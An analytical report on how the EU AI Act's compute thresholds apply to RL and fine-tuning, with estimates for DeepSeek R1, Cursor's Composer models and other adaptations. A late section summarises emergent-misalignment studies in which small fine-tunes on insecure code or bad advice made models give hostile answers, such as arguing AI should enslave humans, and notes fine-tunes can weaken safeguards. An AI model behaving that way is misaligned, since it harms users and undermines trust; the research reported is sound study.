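- **Evaluations.** Khatri and colleagues tested their models every 100 steps with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems. In their standard set-up this added about 21% to the number of rollouts, but the Commission excludes purely diagnostic work.
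- **Training reward models and value functions.** The exclusion covers only their training. The Commission does not mention the compute needed to run a reward model during RL, so the general rule, to count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, probably applies.
- **Failed experiments and exploratory research.** Most of the 400,000 chip-hours at Meta went into comparing methods. If Meta later used the best method in a product, only the compute for that product's own training would count.

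The last exclusion seems to conflict with the rule on discarded samples. The difference is probably whether the work helped produce data that the developer used. Generating and discarding wrong answers to find right ones is part of making the dataset, while generating a whole dataset that turns out to be useless is a failed experiment.

Under the exception for public data, a developer that published all its RL rollouts could argue that the compute used to generate them no longer counts, even though the training would be the same. The Commission made the exception because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason makes sense for text a developer finds online but not for text its own model has just written.

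### Do rollouts "directly contribute"?

The narrower definition clearly covers the updates, but the Commission has not said whether it also covers generating the rollouts, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

One argument for counting generation is that an RL update cannot happen without it. The link is also mathematical. Rollouts often come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being updated, so the training software corrects for the difference with the ratio

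(probability of the token under the current model) / (probability when the model generated it)

The denominator comes from the generation pass, so the results of that pass enter the update directly.

However, the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities in the cumulative count. If compute used to write training data already counted as a direct contribution, there would be much less need for two definitions. Generating a dataset once and then fine-tuning on it is much like RL, except that RL repeats the process at every step. The wording seems to favour this argument slightly, but a cautious developer would calculate the total both ways.

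The next table applies both definitions to the worked example, except that the developer now discards half the rollouts before the reference model processes them.

| Work | FLOP | Narrower definition | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating on the kept rollouts | 2.4 × 10^20 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating the kept rollouts | 0.8 × 10^20 | Unsettled | Counts |
| Running the reference model | 0.8 × 10^20 | Unsettled | Probably counts |
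| Generating the discarded rollouts | 0.8 × 10^20 | Probably does not count | Counts |
| Total | | 2.4 to 4.0 × 10^20 | 4.8 × 10^20 |

The cumulative total is twice the lowest figure under the narrower definition, and would be almost five times the lowest figure if the developer kept only one rollout in ten. Strict filtering reduces the number of updates, so under the narrowest reading, a developer could report less compute while generating just as many rollouts.

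The choice of what to count also affects how much RL an outside developer can do before meeting the one-third criterion. For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit is 5 trillion rollout tokens if only the updates count, 3.75 trillion if generation also counts, and 3 trillion if a reference model's compute counts as well. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, that is 300 to 500 million rollouts. Someone who modifies an ordinary GPAI model may need the narrower total for the one-third criterion and the cumulative total for the 10^25 test.

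American rules avoid part of this problem. California's SB 53 counts compute used for RL whether or not it contributes directly to the weight updates, so the compute used to generate rollouts most likely counts.

### RL by the base model's own developer

DeepSeek's figures are the most useful for comparing RL with pretraining because the company published chip-hours for both. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so its pretraining compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

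DeepSeek first used this base for R1-Zero, an experimental model trained only with RL. The run took 101,000 chip-hours, or 3.8% of the pretraining time. It had 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. Thinking Machines calculates a total of 5.3 million rollouts.

DeepSeek capped the rollouts at 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 at the end. The average was probably much lower. DeepSeek later used an RL-trained model to write solutions for a supervised dataset, in which the mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens and the coding examples about 7,400. Assuming 10,000 tokens per rollout, and counting the reference model,

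10 × (37 × 10^9) × (5.3 × 10^6) × 10^4 ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP

This is 0.6% of the pretraining compute, about a sixth of the share measured in chip-hours. Even if every rollout had reached the cap, the share would be about 2.4%. Counting attention would raise both figures. Estimating from chip-hours at 30% utilisation would give 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the post-training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but the estimate from tokens is well below it.

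R1 took another 41,000 chip-hours of training, plus 5,000 to create its supervised data. Together with R1-Zero, the project used 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of the pretraining time. DeepSeek said the post-training budget for its later model V3.2 was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. The share of FLOP could again be lower than the share of cost.

R1 also shows how hard it can be to apply the cumulative count. DeepSeek fine-tuned the V3 base on a few thousand examples and applied RL. It then had the resulting model write several answers to each of many questions, and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It went back to the V3 base, fine-tuned it on those answers and about 200,000 other examples, and did a second round of RL.

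The compute used to generate the rejected answers counts, unless the data are public. The first round of RL is harder to classify because none of its weights are in the final model. That round trained a model that generated training data for another model, and the Commission excludes compute used to train the parent model in distillation. But the general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the first round clearly contributed.

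The second round had 1,700 steps. If each step had 512 rollouts of 10,000 tokens, as assumed for R1-Zero, the round took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and leaving it out would make the RL total much lower.

None of this changed R1's legal position in the EU. The one-third criterion doesn't apply to a provider's work on its own model, and R1's cumulative total was about a third of the 10^25 threshold on any of these readings. DeepSeek would have needed more than 300 runs like R1-Zero to reach the threshold.

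DeepSeek was an outside modifier when it fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples. The exclusion for parent models clearly applies, so the RL that trained R1 adds nothing to the compute of these smaller models. If the data are private, DeepSeek would have to include in a cumulative count the compute used to generate the examples.

### RL by outside developers

Outside developers have published much smaller runs. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) describe one of the cheapest in *Tina*. They used LoRA and RL to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from Qwen. Their best version cost about $9, with $8 for training and $1 for testing. The paper's experiments cost $798 in total.

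The best version had trained for 450 steps. Each step used 8 prompts with 4 rollouts each, and the rollouts had at most 3,584 tokens. With LoRA, generation, updates and a reference model add up to about 8P per token:

8 × (1.5 × 10^9) × 450 × 32 × 3,584 ≈ 6 × 10^17 FLOP

The lower fallback threshold is more than 50,000 times the compute estimated from tokens. The training took about 8 chip-hours on Nvidia L40S chips. At 30% utilisation, that would be 3 × 10^18 FLOP, five times the estimate from tokens.

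The average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose from 41.2% to 50.6%. The true gain is probably smaller, because Wang and colleagues chose the best of 17 saved versions using the same benchmarks. Other groups' full-parameter RL runs on the same base model cost between $42 and about $3,600.

Training an agent takes more compute because its rollouts are longer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training models with up to 7 billion parameters to plan trips with software tools. Training used 1,000 tasks, with 8 rollouts per task in each of 5 passes, for a total of 40,000 rollouts. Each rollout had at most 30,000 tokens, so the 7-billion-parameter run used no more than about 10^20 FLOP, including attention. That is still less than 1% of the lower fallback threshold.

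A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, did part of the scoring in this project by converting the written travel plans into a form that a program could check. A scoring model with 37 billion active parameters needs 74 billion FLOP to process one token, while updating a 7-billion-parameter model on a token takes 42 billion. Here the larger model processed only the finished plans, but in a project where it read whole rollouts, the scoring could use more compute than the training. Whether a company has to count the scoring compute would then matter a great deal, especially if it buys the scoring from another company and cannot see how much compute that takes.

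The researchers also used a version of the larger model to write examples for supervised fine-tuning before RL. They ran it on 5,000 tasks and kept 1,198 successful attempts. A cumulative count would include the compute used for the roughly 3,800 attempts they discarded, unless they published the data.

ProRL, a long RL run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, is an intermediate case. Khatri and colleagues report that it took 16,000 chip-hours. If the chips were H100s running at 30% utilisation, the run would have used 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about half the lower fallback threshold. At 5% utilisation, which is closer to that of other RL runs, it would have used only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

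The table compares the two ways of estimating compute for the runs where both are possible. The token-based estimates for ScaleRL and Tina are upper limits because they assume every rollout reached the maximum length. The token-based estimate for R1-Zero assumes an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout and leaves out attention compute.

| Run | Trained by | Chip-hours | FLOP from tokens | FLOP from chip-hours at 30% utilisation |
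|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tina, best version | Outside researchers | 8 | 6 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^18 |
| ScaleRL, typical first 1,000 steps | Meta and university researchers | 1,500 | 1 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^21 |
| ScaleRL, longest run | Meta and university researchers | 100,000 | 2 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Base model's developer | 101,000 | 2 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 |

All four runs are below the lower fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the token estimates, but the two largest are well above it by chip-hours. Outside developers could also do RL on this scale if they had the chips, and Cursor has gone further with its Composer models.

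## Has any adaptation of an open model crossed a threshold?

At least two adaptations of an open model have almost certainly crossed the EU's one-third threshold. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2 (March 2026) and Composer 2.5 (May 2026) on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By Cursor's figures, it used about three times the base model's compute for Composer 2 and nearly six times for Composer 2.5, far more than the one-third the EU requires. Both models are probably also above 10^25 FLOP in total, though this depends on what Cursor meant by "compute". Neither appears to reach 10^26.

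### How the base model became public

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn discovered the connection within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local debugging program. The model's internal name in those requests included "kimi-k2p5-rl", and Fynn wrote in a post that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL".

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, soon confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the company should have disclosed it. Robinson put Kimi's share of Composer 2's total training compute at roughly 25%, with Cursor's own work making up the remainder, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), which said that Cursor used Kimi through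 the hosting company Fireworks AI as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

Robinson was responding to criticism that Composer 2 was largely someone else's work, so he had a reason to make Cursor's share look large. His figure is still the best evidence available. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes the training in detail, but its main text gives no total for tokens, chip-hours or FLOP.

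### What Cursor did

Cursor began with continued pretraining on mostly code. It spent most of this stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. It then used RL on coding tasks in environments that imitated real Cursor sessions. Cursor updated all the weights and never trained on the same task twice.

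Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a second adaptation of the same Kimi K2.5 weights, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the first. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild the feature well enough to pass the original tests. The EU's cumulative count would probably include the compute used to create such tasks. On its product page, Cursor puts its own share of Composer 2.5's compute at 85%.

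### From shares to totals

If the base accounts for a share s of the total, then

added compute / base compute = (1 − s) / s

The ratio is 3 for Composer 2 (s = 0.25) and 5.7 for Composer 2.5 (s = 0.15). These ratios are about 9 and 17 times the EU criterion of one third, so Cursor exceeded it with both models. This calculation does not require an estimate of anyone's FLOP.

The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds do require one. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot started from a nearly finished version of its earlier model K2 and trained it on another 15 trillion tokens, then on about 700 billion more in a long-context stage. *Kimi K2* gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the earlier model. Together that is about 31 trillion:

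6 × (32 × 10^9) × (31 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 5.8 × 10^24 and labels its confidence "Likely". Both figures probably leave out some compute, such as Moonshot's own RL. The estimates below start from Epoch AI's figure.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's share of compute, according to Cursor | 25% | 15% |
| Base compute (FLOP) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
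| Compute added by Cursor (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Total (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Added compute ÷ one third of the base's | 9 | 17 |

These totals are calculations from rounded shares. Cursor has not published them.

### How wrong could the estimates be?

Composer 2 would fall below the one-third criterion only if Cursor's compute relative to the base were less than a ninth of what Robinson's figure implies. The base would then account for more than 75% of the total, rather than 25%. For Composer 2.5 to fall below the criterion, the estimate of this ratio would have to be 17 times too high.

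The 10^25 result is less certain. The base model took 5.8 × 10^24, so Cursor had to add only 4.2 × 10^24 to reach that threshold. Composer 2 would fall below it if the estimate of Cursor's own compute were more than 4 times too high, and Composer 2.5 would if the estimate were about 8 times too high. To reach 10^26, Composer 2.5's total would have to be 2.6 times the estimate, and Composer 2's total more than 4 times.

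The most likely source of a large error is the word "compute", which many engineers use to mean chip-hours. RL performs fewer operations per chip-hour than pretraining, so a ratio of chip-hours would overstate Cursor's share of the FLOP. When Epoch AI converts between compute and cost, it assumes utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for RL. In the worst case, Moonshot would have achieved 35% and Cursor 5%, a sevenfold difference.

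Robinson may also have used a different base for his ratio. If he counted only the training that turned K2 into K2.5, the base would be about 3.0 × 10^24, and Cursor's own compute would be about half the estimate above. The table applies these possibilities to both models, and every total includes all of Moonshot's pretraining.

| Assumption | Composer 2: multiple of the one-third line | Composer 2: total FLOP | Composer 2.5: multiple of the one-third line | Composer 2.5: total FLOP |
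|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares are of FLOP | 9 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 17 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Shares are of chip-hours; Cursor's utilisation was half of Moonshot's | 4.5 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 8.5 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Shares are of chip-hours; Cursor's utilisation was a seventh of Moonshot's | 1.3 | 8 × 10^24 | 2.4 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Cursor counted only the K2-to-K2.5 training as the base | 4.7 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 8.8 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
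| Same, with chip-hours and half the utilisation | 2.3 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 4.4 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

The chip-hour rows assume that both companies used equally fast chips. Cursor did its continued pretraining on Nvidia B300s, which are more than twice as fast as the H800s on which Moonshot trained K2. At the same utilisation, a B300 performs more FLOP per hour, so the assumption understates Cursor's compute. If Cursor also used B300s for RL and counted each chip-hour equally, Composer 2 would probably be above 10^25 FLOP even in the third row.

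Sanger wrote in a post that Cursor did continued pretraining and "high-compute RL (a 4x scale-up)", but the "4x" is ambiguous. He may have meant that the total compute was four times the base model's, which would match Robinson's figure of a quarter for the base model's share, or that Cursor used four times as much RL as it had for an earlier Composer model.

Whether the EU's one-third test counts the compute used to generate rollouts matters less here. Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if almost 90% of Cursor's compute were excluded, and generation accounts for only about a quarter of the FLOP in a simple RL run, or somewhat more if the developer discards many rollouts.

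### Is so much training physically plausible?

At 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough for RL on 68 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Moonshot used to pretrain the base. The true number was probably much lower, because attention makes long sequences need more compute. It is still a lot for the time available. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and the internal name that Fynn found includes "0317", which looks like the date 17 March. If so, Cursor had seven weeks, unless it got early access to the model.

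To perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in seven weeks, Cursor and Fireworks would have needed about 9,000 chips with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, running constantly at 20% utilisation, or 18,000 at 10%. Cursor also trained partly with 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which these chips process faster, so they could have needed half as many.

Cursor's infrastructure was built for work on roughly this scale. At 200,000 tokens per rollout, producing 68 trillion tokens in seven weeks would require about 80 new rollouts per second. The technical report describes clusters that can each start more than 500 coding environments per second and run hundreds of thousands at a time. Cursor, which investors valued at $29.3 billion, could also have afforded to rent this many chips. But the tight schedule makes the higher estimates for Composer 2 somewhat doubtful.

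Cursor's next model provides a rough check on the estimate for Composer 2.5. In its announcement of Composer 2.5, Cursor said it was training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that comes to 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said in June that the model had 1.5 trillion parameters and the partners had trained it on more than 100,000 chips, according to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026), a Chinese news report. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 chips with the same peak speed would perform 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP in a little over two months. The companies announced their partnership in April and had finished training by mid-June, so the estimate is about the right size.

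The new model was probably Grok 4.5, which *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes as the first that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. The companies trained their new model from scratch, so it isn't an adaptation and the one-third criterion doesn't apply.

### Does the AI Act apply to Composer?

The criterion applies to modifications of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Kimi K2.5 is clearly a GPAI model because it handles text, images and video, and its training compute is almost 60 times the indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Composer is harder to classify because Cursor describes it as a specialised coding model. Cursor could compare it to the chess model that the European Commission gives as an example of a model too narrow to count as GPAI.

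The comparison is weak. Composer takes instructions in ordinary language and returns text, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes, and can produce images by calling other tools. Cursor's technical report lists answering questions, writing plans and monitoring long-running jobs among Composer's uses. Software engineering also includes varied work such as data analysis and web research. Nothing suggests that training on code removed most of the base model's other abilities. Composer is therefore probably a GPAI model, although Cursor has published few results outside coding to help prove it.

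Cursor is also the most likely provider, because it decided how to train the model and offers it under its own name through its coding tool. If customers in the EU can use that tool, Cursor has placed the model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. Fireworks ran some of the RL inference in Europe, but this doesn't affect who the provider is. Moonshot placed the original Kimi K2.5 on the market and did not direct Cursor's work.

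The Commission also considers who controls the weights. The technical report describes a training cluster that sent updated weights to Fireworks after every step, so Cursor directed the changes and Fireworks served the model. Without that detail, Moonshot's statement that Cursor used Kimi on a platform hosted by Fireworks could suggest that Fireworks was in control. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The provider could now be Cursor or another part of SpaceX, depending on how the two organise their business.

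If Cursor is the provider and Composer's cumulative compute is above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, and Cursor would have had to notify the Commission. The gap in the rules for modifications that use less than a third of the original model's training compute does not apply, because Cursor added far more than that.

Cursor could contest the presumption with evidence that Composer does not match the most advanced models, but its own marketing makes this difficult. Cursor's product page advertises "frontier-level intelligence" and reports the following scores, in per cent. For the two rival models, the scores on public benchmarks are those reported by each model's developer.

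| Benchmark | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| CursorBench 3.1, best setting | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |

All three benchmarks test coding, so Cursor could argue that Composer is weaker elsewhere. The base model scores 148 on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, compared with 159 for GPT-5.5. Stronger models have also come out since May, which helps Cursor because the Commission compares a model with the best ones at the time. The argument would be reasonable for general knowledge but hard to make for software engineering, which is closely related to finding and exploiting security flaws.

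Neither Moonshot's statement nor Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 mentions the AI Act. Cursor may still have notified the Commission, since providers submit notifications through a secure platform.

Cursor also keeps training its model after release. It uses real customers' interactions as reward signals for RL and can ship an improved version several times a day, so the total training compute keeps growing. Each customer's session can become a rollout, although Cursor would have spent that compute anyway to answer the customer. The Commission's rule on synthetic data suggests that this compute should count if Cursor trains on the output, but its guidelines don't cover training data that a model produces while serving customers.

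Composer is below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, even if the base model's compute counts. SpaceX's revenue therefore doesn't affect Composer's status under that law.

### Other heavy adaptations

No other well-documented adaptation by an outside developer comes close to Composer. Llemma, a mathematics model from EleutherAI and several universities, was an early example of continued pretraining. Its developers started from Meta's Code Llama and trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 200 billion tokens. Meta had trained that base on about 2.5 trillion tokens, so Llemma added about 8% to the token count.

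Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used a lot of compute for an adaptation, but little relative to its very large base model. Nvidia compressed Llama 3.1 405B to 253 billion parameters, then trained it on about 153 billion tokens to recover and improve its abilities. It also used about 140,000 H100-hours for RL. In total, the adaptation took roughly 3 or 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

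INTELLECT-3, from the start-up Prime Intellect, may be the closest to the EU's one-third criterion after Composer. The company applied supervised fine-tuning and RL to GLM-4.5-Air, which has 12 billion active parameters, on 512 H200 chips over two months. That is about 740,000 chip-hours, including test runs that the Commission would probably exclude. At 5 to 20% utilisation, the chips would have performed 1.3 to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The base model's developer, Z.ai, reported training the larger GLM-4.5 on about 23 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for GLM-4.5-Air, training the base model took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and INTELLECT-3's share would be between 8 and 32%. Assuming the usual 30% utilisation would raise the share to 47%, but 30% is too high for a project with so much RL.

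Adaptations for coding agents are usually much smaller. Kimi-Dev, which Moonshot built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, added about 0.8% in its largest continued-pretraining run.

Companies extend their own models much more heavily than outsiders do. Meta trained Code Llama 70B on 1 trillion additional tokens, half as many as it had used for the underlying Llama 2. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, then on another 5.5 trillion to make Qwen2.5-Coder. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the largest of these examples, with roughly twice the compute of K2. The table compares them with the outside adaptations.

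| Adaptation | Base | Added compute (FLOP) | Share of the base's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By outside developers** | | | |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 570% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 300% |
| INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | 1.3 to 5.2 × 10^23 | 8 to 32% |
| Llemma, 7 billion parameters | Code Llama | 8 × 10^21 | 8% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B | 3 to 4 × 10^23 | 1% |
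| Kimi-Dev, largest continued pretraining | Qwen2.5-72B | 6.5 × 10^22 | 0.8% |
| Hermes 4, 405 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.4 × 10^23 | 0.4% |
| **By the base model's developer** | | | |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Code Llama, 70 billion parameters | Llama 2 | 4.2 × 10^23 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 31% |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | Apertus | 1.9 × 10^23 | 27% |

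An outsider who gave Kimi K2 as much further training as Moonshot did to make K2.5 would have used three times the compute set by the one-third criterion. Because Moonshot extended its own model, the Commission would probably treat K2.5 as the same model as K2. Moonshot published K2 in July 2025, just before the AI Act's duties for new GPAI models began. It could therefore argue that it has until August 2027 to comply for K2.5, which it released in 2026. Cursor could not use this argument for Composer, which it released two months after K2.5.

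### What it costs to reach each threshold

At 30% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. Renting one cost $2.95 per hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The next table uses that price, and its last column assumes 10% utilisation, which is more realistic for RL. The one-third and fallback rows refer to the EU's criterion for modifiers.

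| Compute to add | FLOP | H100-hours at 30% | Cost at 30% | Cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fallback | 3.3 × 10^22 | 31,000 | $92,000 | $280,000 |
| One third of Apertus, 8 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10^23 | 220,000 | $660,000 | $2 million |
| One third of Kimi K2.5 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.8 million | $5.3 million | $16 million |
| Higher fallback | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.1 million | $9.2 million | $28 million |
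| 10^25 | 10^25 | 9.4 million | $28 million | $83 million |
| One third of Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 × 10^25 | 12 million | $35 million | $105 million |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 94 million | $280 million | $830 million |

Actual prices vary. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for mid-October, almost 30% more than the actual transaction price. Newer chips aren't necessarily cheaper for this work, because a B300 rents for 3.7 times as much as an H100 but is only about two and a half times as fast at 16-bit precision. The table also leaves out salaries, data, failed experiments and the ordinary processors that run coding environments during RL.

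A small company or a university group with a good grant could afford the lower fallback, which 1,000 H100s would reach in just over a day. The same cluster would take about two and a half months to reach a third of Kimi K2.5's compute, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Other large open-weight models are similar. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took between 4.2 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a third of that compute would cost $4 million to $5 million at 30% utilisation.

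Composer was far more expensive. At the H100 price, the compute Cursor added would cost $48 million to $144 million for Composer 2 and $91 million to $272 million for Composer 2.5, depending on utilisation. Few companies outside the leading AI developers have the budget to add 10^26 FLOP.

The cheapest way to produce a model above 10^25 FLOP is to start from a model just below it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider would need to add 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the base's compute, which would cost roughly $830,000 at 30% utilisation. This added compute is less than a tenth of what the one-third criterion requires, so the unsettled case of a small modification that crosses 10^25 could arise in practice. However, the base's compute is an estimate, and the margin is too small to be sure that the base itself is below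 the threshold.

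## Does fine-tuning compute show how much a model has changed?

Compute is a poor guide to how much a fine-tune has changed a model. Some fine-tunes have sharply changed a model's abilities or behaviour with less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute that the EU's one-third criterion requires, while a run that meets the criterion may barely change the model. But compute is easy to calculate in advance, and other measures cost more and are harder to apply.

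### The case for compute

In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), the AI Office defended training compute as the best available measure for legal certainty, though an imperfect one. The Office thought benchmarks were still too immature to classify models reliably. It also wanted a test that companies could easily check themselves, since many would need to know whether the rules applied to them. The Office was discussing which models count as GPAI models, but its reasons apply at least as well to fine-tuners, who are more numerous and often smaller.

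A company can calculate fine-tuning compute before training, but it cannot calculate in advance how much the model's behaviour will change. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no technique for predicting the largest behavioural change a given amount of fine-tuning could cause, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. Under a purely behavioural rule, a company would learn whether it had a provider's duties only after paying for the training.

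Using a fraction also treats models of different sizes alike, and the Commission did not want to discourage people from modifying small ones. The fraction reflects how much new data the modifier used, so it is a sensible test for the copyright policy and the data summary, regardless of how the training affects the model's abilities.

Another argument is that the original provider of a systemic-risk model is already responsible for the effects of small modifications. The Commission's view is that this provider could not foresee the effects of a very large modification, which implies that it should foresee those of small ones. The argument is weaker for ordinary GPAI models, whose providers have no duty to assess systemic risk. The April 2025 draft also assumed, without evidence, that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk.

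### Small fine-tunes with large effects

In the best-known counterexample, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer did not mention. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by arguing that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

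In a control experiment, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The model trained on this data showed almost none of the bad behaviour. The two fine-tunes used nearly the same amount of compute, so compute cannot explain the difference.

The researchers found a weaker effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that they fine-tuned with LoRA. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the compute was about

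4 × (32 × 10^9) × (6,000 × 500) ≈ 4 × 10^17 FLOP

A third of the base model's training compute is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 4 million times as much.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. The effect appeared in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it in a larger model. The version of Betley and colleagues' study that *Nature* published in 2026 reports rates of up to 50%. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change. A model that goes through both rounds of fine-tuning has used more compute than after the first round, but ends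 up close to the original model.

It is less clear that these fine-tunes change systemic risk in the legal sense, because the AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's high-impact capabilities, and a hostile model is not necessarily more capable. The problem also appeared more often on the eight questions than on a broader set. Still, a company building a product on such a model would want to know about the change.

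Small fine-tunes can also greatly improve a model's abilities. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions from a Google reasoning model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's correct answers on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, rose from 8 to 15.

The researchers chose the 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for their quality, difficulty and variety. Training on the whole pool took 56 times as many chip-hours, and the resulting model solved only one more problem. A model trained on 1,000 questions picked at random solved 11 in total.

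The table compares these runs with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which improved far more on the same competition through reinforcement learning. The s1 figures assume 30% utilisation. The third column shows how many times more compute the one-third criterion would require, although the criterion would not apply to DeepSeek's training of its own model.

| Fine-tune | Added compute (FLOP) | One third of the base's compute ÷ added compute | Change |
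|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 6,000 examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4 × 10^17 | 4 million | Some hostile answers on unrelated topics |
| s1, 1,000 selected questions | 7 × 10^18 | 160,000 | AIME score from 27% to 50% |
| s1, 1,000 random questions | About 7 × 10^18 | 160,000 | From 27% to 37% |
| s1, all 59,000 questions | 4 × 10^20 | 2,700 | From 27% to 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2 × 10^22 | 55 | From 16% to 78% |

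With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two could be chance. The base models probably already had much of the ability, and the fine-tuning taught them to use it by reasoning at greater length. A regulator concerned with what a released model can do would still have to account for the improvement.

Researchers have also repeatedly found that small fine-tunes can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the developer intending it.

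### Large runs with small effects

The opposite case follows from how slowly models improve with more data of the same kind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results of several hundred training runs at Google's DeepMind. It predicts a model's loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from its parameters P and training tokens D:

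L = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

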